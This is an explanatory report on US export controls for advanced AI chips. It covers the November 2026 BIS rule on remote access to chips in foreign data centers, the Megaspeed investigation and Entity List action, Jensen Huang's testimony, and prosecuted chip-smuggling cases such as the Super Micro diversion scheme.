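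The committee also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would extend BIS's export control powers to cloud access and so let it regulate the rental itself. Without the bill, BIS has to attach conditions to the chip's export or to a later transfer. The committee evidently thought BIS could regulate rentals this way, since it said only that the bill would "simplify" matters.

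A broad rule was likely to meet resistance, as the AI Diffusion Rule had. The Trump administration abandoned that rule amid protests from industry and US partners and allies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign governments had objected to rationing chips to countries that had no part in the dispute between the US and China. When BIS acted on remote access in November, it targeted Chinese customers and a short list of countries.

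### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the rule on November 16 and published it three days later as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

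The rule creates two license requirements, and a shipment can fall under both.

| | Remote access | Higher-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| When a supplier needs a license | The chips are for a data center that will give companies from China or similar countries more than a set amount of computing power | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| Where it applies | Data centers in any country | Those five countries, and any that the Commerce Secretary adds |
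| What is exempt | Commercial recommender systems | Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier files reports |

The first requirement covers customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. China here includes Hong Kong. The requirement also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a reseller.

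The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS already uses for single chips, added up across all the chips the customer can use. Each B200 counts for 36,000 units, so 333 B200s or about 760 H200s stay just within the limit. For a company like ByteDance, that is very little. A training run that would occupy the whole Malaysian project for one day would take 333 B200s about three and a half months, even if both groups of chips worked equally efficiently.

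A customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its order among "linked data centers", because BIS counts their chips together, according to Morrison Foerster. These are sites on a shared network that balance work and copy data as if they were one. Sites without such a connection count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of several unrelated operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them.

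It is harder to tell whether the limit applies to each Chinese company in a shared data center or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in China, while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies". Ten unrelated customers renting 100 B200s each would individually be under the limit, but together they would use three times the permitted amount.

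A supplier needs the license if it has "knowledge" of the intended use when it sells or transfers the chips. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS also requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This requirement partly matches the customer checks that Alperovitch had proposed.

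The license requirement can arise after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for the change. This applies even if the owner or operator had no part in the original export and the chips are now inside a foreign-made server. BIS usually disregards small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but it makes no exception here.

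These provisions let BIS regulate chips in foreign data centers without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. Because they regulate the movement and use of the chip, BIS did not have to withdraw its opinion that cloud computing is not an export. Lawyers at Wiley conclude that the rule narrows that opinion considerably without overturning it. The approach also seems to leave a gap, because a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported. The committee had wanted separate restrictions for providers in the United States.

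Under the second requirement, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to the five countries, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, whoever the customer is. American companies are exempt as long as the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not apply to the first requirement. Microsoft could install B200s in Malaysia without a license, but its supplier would need one if the supplier knew that Microsoft planned to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance.

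The exemption for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, may turn out to be important because ByteDance and Alibaba, the two companies the committee named, operate some of the largest in the world. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. But a B200 can be used both to rank videos and to train a language model, so the exemption will work as intended only if data center operators can tell which their customers are doing. Customers have good commercial reasons to keep that private.

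BIS also used the rule to make two changes unrelated to renting. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and it made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the license requirements to persuade a foundry that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. The committee had complained in April that Chinese designers were exploiting exceptions in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the second change restores limits on Chinese shell companies ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung.

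The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The public can comment until January 19, and BIS may still revise the rule.

### How the rule applies to Aolani

Suppose Aolani orders another 1,000 B200s for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. The supplier now needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and Aolani cannot use the exemption for American companies. The supplier also needs a license because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing and 1,000 B200s are three times the limit. The full project, at 1.3 billion, is more than 100 times the limit.

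If Aolani was using chips already in Malaysia to supply ByteDance above the limit before November 19, it has until February to get a license or, in the words of the rule, "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the hardware its main customer needs. If the chips had arrived but ByteDance had not yet started using them, Aolani would need a license before the service began.

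ByteDance might claim the recommender exemption for part of the work, but training a chatbot or answering its users' requests presumably would not qualify.

The rule is less strict than McGuire suggests when he writes that it "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of chips that it cannot buy. BIS will review applications case by case, with no stated presumption against them, whereas a ByteDance subsidiary that applied to buy the chips for the same building would face a presumption of denial. Renting is still easier than buying on paper. BIS could still refuse every application, and Moolenaar seems to expect it to be firm. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), his committee's press release, he welcomed the rule and said that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS's first decisions on existing data centers will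 be better evidence of its intentions than the wording of the rule.

### Objections from operators and governments

In an alert to data center operators, cloud companies and others, Morrison Foerster singles out the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment. An operator with several connected data centers may have to separate the computing power it sells to Chinese customers from the rest. That would make its network less efficient, because operators link sites to send work wherever there is spare capacity.

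The firm also objects that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators had reason to think those arrangements were lawful, based on what BIS said in 2009 and 2014. Suggesting that they were always violations would expose companies to penalties for following the government's advice and make operators more cautious about applying for a license that requires them to describe what they have been doing.

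The exemption for American companies is an obvious grievance for the five countries. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers now needs a US license to expand in its own country, while an American competitor can build there without one. Washington has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. In a restrained first public response, Singapore's government said it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

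China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

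## Buyers that hide their Chinese ownership

Until November 2026, Singaporean cloud companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without the US license that Chinese companies needed, so Chinese buyers had a reason to work through companies that looked Singaporean. The Megaspeed case dominated the debate in Washington in late 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, ordered billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware, and its main customer was Alibaba. Nobody has yet established who really controlled Megaspeed or whether any of its chips went to China.

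### Which facts decide whether a sale needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies US export controls based on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not where the buyer is registered. A supplier therefore needed a license to sell a B200 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns.

This test applies to companies, regardless of the nationality of the people behind them. A cloud business that a Chinese citizen builds in Singapore, with no parent company in China, can pass. A company in China that pays a Singaporean to hold its shares should fail, but its documents may look the same to a seller. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out who provided the money and who makes the decisions.

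The Entity List works differently, because it names particular organizations. BIS can add a company from any country, wherever its parent is.

Prosecutors have to prove that a seller broke the rules willfully, but BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company didn't know who the buyer was.

### The suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries

A listed company can keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not named. BIS tried to stop this with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's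 *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce.

Suspending the Affiliates Rule has a limited effect on AI chip sales, because the headquarters test already covers some of the same buyers. If a listed Chinese company owns 60% of a Thai firm, it is normally the firm's ultimate parent, so the sale already requires a license. The Affiliates Rule would extend the requirement to firms with no single parent, such as one in which two listed companies each held 25%. It would also cover the many goods that BIS does not control by headquarters. Even with the rule in force, a listed company could avoid it by holding a 49% stake and gaining control through a private agreement.

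In April the House Select Committee on China asked Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act (H.R. 4530), one of three bills it recommended to stop "tool diversion". The history of the Affiliates Rule is a good argument for a law on shell companies. BIS can suspend its own rule whenever the administration wants to ease tensions with Beijing, but it could not suspend an ownership test in a statute unless Congress allowed it to.

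### Chinese-owned companies inside the United States

Neither the headquarters test nor the Affiliates Rule applies to a delivery between two American addresses, because nothing leaves the country. McGuire calls this a loophole, citing Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. Inspur is one of China's largest server makers, and the US government put it on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for the Chinese military. A chip supplier needed a license to ship to Inspur in China but not to sell the same chips to Aivres.

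Aivres could then build the chips into servers and export them. It needed no license to send them to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent until the November 2026 rule required one. That rule does not affect the sale in California.

Nvidia has said it does not plan to sell to Aivres, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters.

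### How Megaspeed became a large buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes 7Road International as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. But Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed was a spin-off of a "Chinese government-owned cloud company" (Cotton, 2025).

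Megaspeed's ownership changed in November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world. A holding company belonging to Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed, transferred it to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. These details come from a New York Times investigation that McGuire summarizes. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data center. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, not enough to buy two of the server racks it later ordered.

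The timing is suspicious, because Megaspeed acquired a Singaporean parent just as having a Chinese one became a serious obstacle. But companies also reorganize to comply with new rules, which is lawful if the new owner is really in charge. When Singapore's government investigated Megaspeed in 2025, it described Alice Huang as one of the company's "key controllers", so the transfer evidently did not end her influence. That alone does not show that a company in China was the ultimate parent. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, writes only that Megaspeed's web of ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

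Alibaba then committed to becoming Megaspeed's main customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise billions of dollars and buy chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and press reports call it Southeast Asia's largest importer of such hardware.

### What Megaspeed's records list

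Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this is much more than Megaspeed spent on hardware, because the records include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed about $2.5 billion of the largest orders with Aivres. One order, from July 2025, was for 249 "modules" of the GB300, a later Blackwell product, costing $804 million. At about $3.2 million each, the modules were probably full racks of 72 chips, which would total nearly 18,000 chips.

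Alibaba's subsidiary Apex appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. In March 2025 it agreed to pay a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, or about $3.4 million each. If these were racks of a similar kind, the deposit would have covered roughly the full price of the hardware, so Alibaba would have paid in advance for machines that Megaspeed would own.

Two of the orders to Aivres also seem to match agreements with Alibaba:

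- A GB300 rack performs 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The 249 racks would therefore supply 249 × 180, or 44,820 petaflops. A $1.1 billion agreement listed with Alibaba's contracts adds exactly 44,820 petaflops of capacity.
- Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres for $547 million. An Alibaba agreement worth $445 million covers 2,248 computing modules.

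The matching figures suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines to fill particular Alibaba orders. They also suggest that the $13.3 billion counts some equipment twice, once when Megaspeed bought it and again when Alibaba rented it.

This makes Megaspeed look less like an independent company that rents out computing power. But paying in advance does not make a customer its supplier's parent company, and until November 2026 BIS's published advice treated renting computing power as lawful. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers delivered, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the licenses that some sales may have required. AsiaOne says the documents "do not show hardware reaching China".

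### Supplies after June 2025 and the racks in Shanghai

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Speedmatrix recorded the GB300 order with Aivres in July 2025. McGuire writes that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, potentially including Aivres. The records only partly support McGuire's claim, because they show an order but not a delivery.

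Nvidia's internal list stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, but server makers that had already bought Nvidia chips could still supply Megaspeed unless Nvidia told them not to. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only 17 months later. Until then, other suppliers had no official notice that the US government considered it a risk.

The strongest evidence that restricted hardware entered China comes from loan documents. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Business Times in late November, reported that two companies had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, used a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The lender's filing gives the rack's serial number. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the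 site when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

Kezhan's parent company is in Tokyo, but that would not have made the shipment lawful, because Blackwell chips need a license to enter China regardless of who owns the buyer.

The filings show where the hardware was, but they do not by themselves connect it to Megaspeed's orders. Nvidia could probably use the serial number to identify the rack's first buyer, and investigators could then trace it from company to company. If the rack was one of the 249 that Speedmatrix ordered, that would be much better evidence of diversion than Alice Huang's link to the building.

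### The state of the investigations

The Departments of Commerce and Justice say Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes the handover as a pause in Commerce's own inquiry. It found no reports of charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11. House Democrats have asked for records of how Commerce handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

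Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. The Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that she left the company in August 2025. Megaspeed calls its business lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

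BIS filed a rule on November 23, 2026 that added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. Exporters now need a license to send them any item under BIS's control, and BIS will presume against granting it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion occurred. BIS can list a company on evidence that would be too weak to convict it. Alibaba disputed the listing of Apex and said its subsidiary had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

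Megaspeed's 2024 accounts showed seven subsidiaries, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. BIS listed only five companies besides Megaspeed and Apex, so at least two of the subsidiaries are missing from the list, unless Megaspeed has closed or sold them. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, the restrictions would have covered the missing subsidiaries automatically.

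### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. Congress is examining his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang because it could bear on what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and on whether she obtained confidential information, which he denies giving her.

On December 1, members of two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for 12 hours. *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (Curi, 2026) reports that his prepared statement said Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that recent press reports raised further questions. He thus described only what he had believed in the past and no longer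 vouched for the company. McGuire reports that Huang also told senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers.

Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of diverting them to China or planning to. This is a narrower claim than saying that Nvidia's sales were lawful. A seller can have legal knowledge of diversion if it was aware that diversion was highly probable, even if it did not believe diversion was happening. A sale to Megaspeed could also have broken the rules without any diversion if the company's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Huang did not discuss Megaspeed's ownership in his written statement.

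Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position that there was little or no smuggling. According to Mast, Huang said he did not know or could not recall in response to most questions, including those about Megaspeed's business model. Mast called this "willful blindness". Export law can treat such deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Moolenaar said Huang had been "very naive" about China.

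Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that he would demand that the company preserve all its relevant records. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

McGuire was most dissatisfied that Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang told senators that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. McGuire thinks Nvidia may have ignored warning signs, such as Megaspeed's recent change of owner and its lack of money and experience. Those signs were good reasons to investigate, but some are common in this business. Aolani, for example, also had little hardware before a Chinese customer made a much larger project possible, and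 the Select Committee did not accuse it of being a Chinese shell company.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang also cited new monitoring software but said no company could stop smuggling on its own.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Chinese companies have used a similar method to get chips made. The United States has severely restricted exports to Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC chiplet inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that manufacturers combine with others in one package. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC had made nearly three million of these chiplets for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Sophgo had ordered them as its own product and then diverted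 them to Huawei.

Sophgo hid its customer rather than posing as a foreign firm, though the committee presents the case under the heading of shell companies. TSMC would therefore have learned nothing new by checking where Sophgo was headquartered. It needed to recognize that the design was for an AI processor or that Huawei would receive it. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty and has stopped working with other firms over similar concerns.

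The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 made it harder for a designer to mislead a foundry in this way. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the foundry can rebut the presumption. It can do so under the 30-billion-transistor exception, or under another exception for chips that have no high-bandwidth memory and stay below different transistor limits. According to the committee, a Chinese designer could use these exceptions and still get an AI chip that exceeds US performance limits.

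The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions. Morrison Foerster explains that the ones available to an unapproved designer now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. This addresses the committee's complaint but gives a Chinese designer a reason to acquire a nominal foreign parent. A packaging company can check a chip's transistor count more easily than who controls the chip's designer.

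### What would settle the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed may have been a lawful rental company, an unlawful buyer, a smuggler, or some combination. The answer depends first on who owned it and where the chips went. The table covers restricted chips that suppliers sent to Southeast Asia before November 19, 2026, and assumes nobody obtained a license.

| Headquarters of Megaspeed's ultimate parent | Where the chips went | Likely legal position |
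|---|---|---|
| Outside China | They stayed in Southeast Asia | Lawful, even if Alibaba used the chips remotely |
| Outside China | Some went on to China | The sales to Megaspeed may have been lawful, but the shipments to China were not |
| China | They stayed in Southeast Asia | The sales to Megaspeed were unlawful, although nobody smuggled anything into China |
| China | Some went on to China | Both the sales to Megaspeed and the shipments to China were unlawful |

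The lawful outcome is less certain than it appears in the table, because BIS now questions some earlier data center arrangements with Chinese users and lawyers dispute its view.

What each party knew then determines who is responsible and how severe the penalty can be. If Megaspeed lied about its owner and a supplier had made a reasonable effort to check, prosecutors would have a case against Megaspeed's managers but probably not against the supplier. If the supplier suspected the truth and avoided asking, it could face criminal charges too. Nvidia's files from November 2023, when it certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, would be better evidence of what Nvidia knew or suspected than the size of later orders.

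## How chips and servers are smuggled into China

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad may be acting lawfully, but anyone who takes restricted chips into mainland China without a license breaks US law, so smugglers have to hide where the hardware is going. In the largest case raised at the April hearing, US prosecutors say people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing hardware on to China. The prosecutors have specified only about $510 million of servers that went to China. On December 8, 2026, they added a defendant who they say ordered servers for Megaspeed.

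### The usual route

In its April report, the House Select Committee on China listed six smuggling cases, five from the United States and one from Singapore. No single case includes every step below, but together they show how the smuggling works.

1. Someone sets up or recruits a front company, which orders the chips for a customer it keeps hidden. One such company was Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, which never took part in a real estate deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).
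2. The real customers send money. In a Los Angeles case, companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for the chips, although the front company, ALX Solutions, had declared other end users.
3. The front company assures the seller that the chips are not going to China, often by signing a certificate.
4. The goods travel through Southeast Asia, usually Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.
5. The smugglers change the labels, boxes or customs papers. In an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers took instructions from a Chinese-language group chat. They relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and misdescribed them as "adapters" for export.
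6. The hardware enters China, while the records still show it in the hands of the declared buyer.

Analysts and the Commerce Department had already identified the Southeast Asian route, and Alperovitch blamed poor enforcement for its survival.

Smugglers have to deceive different people depending on where their front company is. A front company in Florida can buy chips from an American supplier without an export license, but it then has to get them past US customs. A front company in Thailand has to deceive the manufacturer, which exports the servers itself and is supposed to check who will use them.

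The November 2026 rule makes the Thai method harder, because BIS can now examine a Thai buyer before anything ships. It will probably do less to stop front companies in the United States, because a smuggler who declares chips as adapters is unlikely to apply for a license.

### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in New York announced the charges on March 19, 2026, in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. There were three defendants:

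- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development;
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody had an export license. The defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep Super Micro's compliance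 staff from finding out.

The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. It dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story.

As Company-1 bought more, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

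The auditors also expected to see the servers. Prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China, so the defendants staged thousands of non-working copies at the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Some of these dummies were in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS froze all shipments to Company-1 within days, and that the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March.

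The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker as they then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

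A dummy with the right serial number could stand in for a server already in China, unless someone tried to turn it on.

Prosecutors say Sun and the unnamed broker used the hair dryer. Moolenaar mistakenly said in his prepared opening statement that it was Liaw and a conspirator.

### Pleas, trial and the company's response

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to a fourth count related to obstruction of justice. Liaw had pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did.

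Liaw's trial was due to begin in November. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the three men had deceived the company and that their alleged conduct broke its rules. Super Micro cut ties with them, Liaw resigned from the board, and the company appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors began investigating the alleged scheme and the company's wider trade compliance, with help from a law firm and a consultancy. The company says the indictment has not affected its operations.

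The prosecutors' account partly supports Liang, since the defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance staff, among others. But one of the accused was a founder and director, and the sales brought the company revenue.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort, and said Alibaba was one of several final customers. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report or reach OBON. Alibaba told Bloomberg it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment.

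### What the $2.5 billion measures

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. People at the hearing used this figure in different ways.

| Source | What the $2.5 billion describes |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Company-1's purchases from Super Micro |
| House Select Committee on China | Servers the defendants allegedly diverted to China |
| Alperovitch | Servers allegedly diverted, in one passage, and sales, in another |
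| Moolenaar | The size of the "chip smuggling case" |

Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, went to China. That figure covers only servers assembled in the United States and diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest of the two years, the March announcement refers to "massive quantities" without giving a value.

If the allegations are correct, the servers smuggled into China were probably worth well over $510 million. That figure covers only a few weeks and leaves out any servers assembled elsewhere. Prosecutors also describe Company-1 as a pass-through, and a company using most of its servers would not have needed thousands of dummy servers or false leases. An FBI official said in the announcement that the defendants conspired to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to buyers in China.

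But not every server necessarily went to China. If Company-1 is OBON, it may have had a use for some of them, since Quartz reports that OBON created Siam AI, a Thai cloud project. The committee should have said that the defendants allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary and diverted at least $510 million worth to China.

Prosecutors have not said how many chips the $510 million bought. At the price Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded for its H200 servers, about $243,000 each, it would pay for about 2,100 servers, or nearly 17,000 chips at eight per server. ByteDance's project in Malaysia cost about $70,000 per B200 chip, including other equipment. At that price, the $510 million would pay for about 7,300 chips. Even the low end of this likely range is a large shipment for a few weeks.

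### The charges involving Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, to the case against Liaw and Chang (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao is also a fugitive.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The US attorney in Manhattan said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

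The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. BIS had cited only a risk of diversion when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List two weeks earlier, but prosecutors now say that diversion took place. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant. Scribner adds that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's Jensen Huang broke the law.

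If prosecutors prove the charges, they will have shown that some of the servers bought for Megaspeed or its customers went to China. That would not necessarily establish who owned Megaspeed or explain the Blackwell racks in Shanghai. The alleged scheme involved Super Micro's servers, whereas Megaspeed's subsidiary placed its largest recorded orders with Aivres.

### The other cases

The table shows the status of each case on the date given, and the older ones may have moved on since.

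| Case | Hardware and value | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore arrests | Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips | Through Singapore | Nine people arrested, three of them charged (February 2025) |
| ALX Solutions | Restricted AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged (August 2025) |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; further H100 and H200 exports stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged (November 2025) |
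| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Network in the US, Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong | One guilty plea; two other people charged (December 2025) |
| Thai-front order | 750 servers for about $170 million, never delivered | Thailand | Three people charged (March 2026) |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea (October 2026); one defendant awaiting trial and two fugitives (December 2026) |

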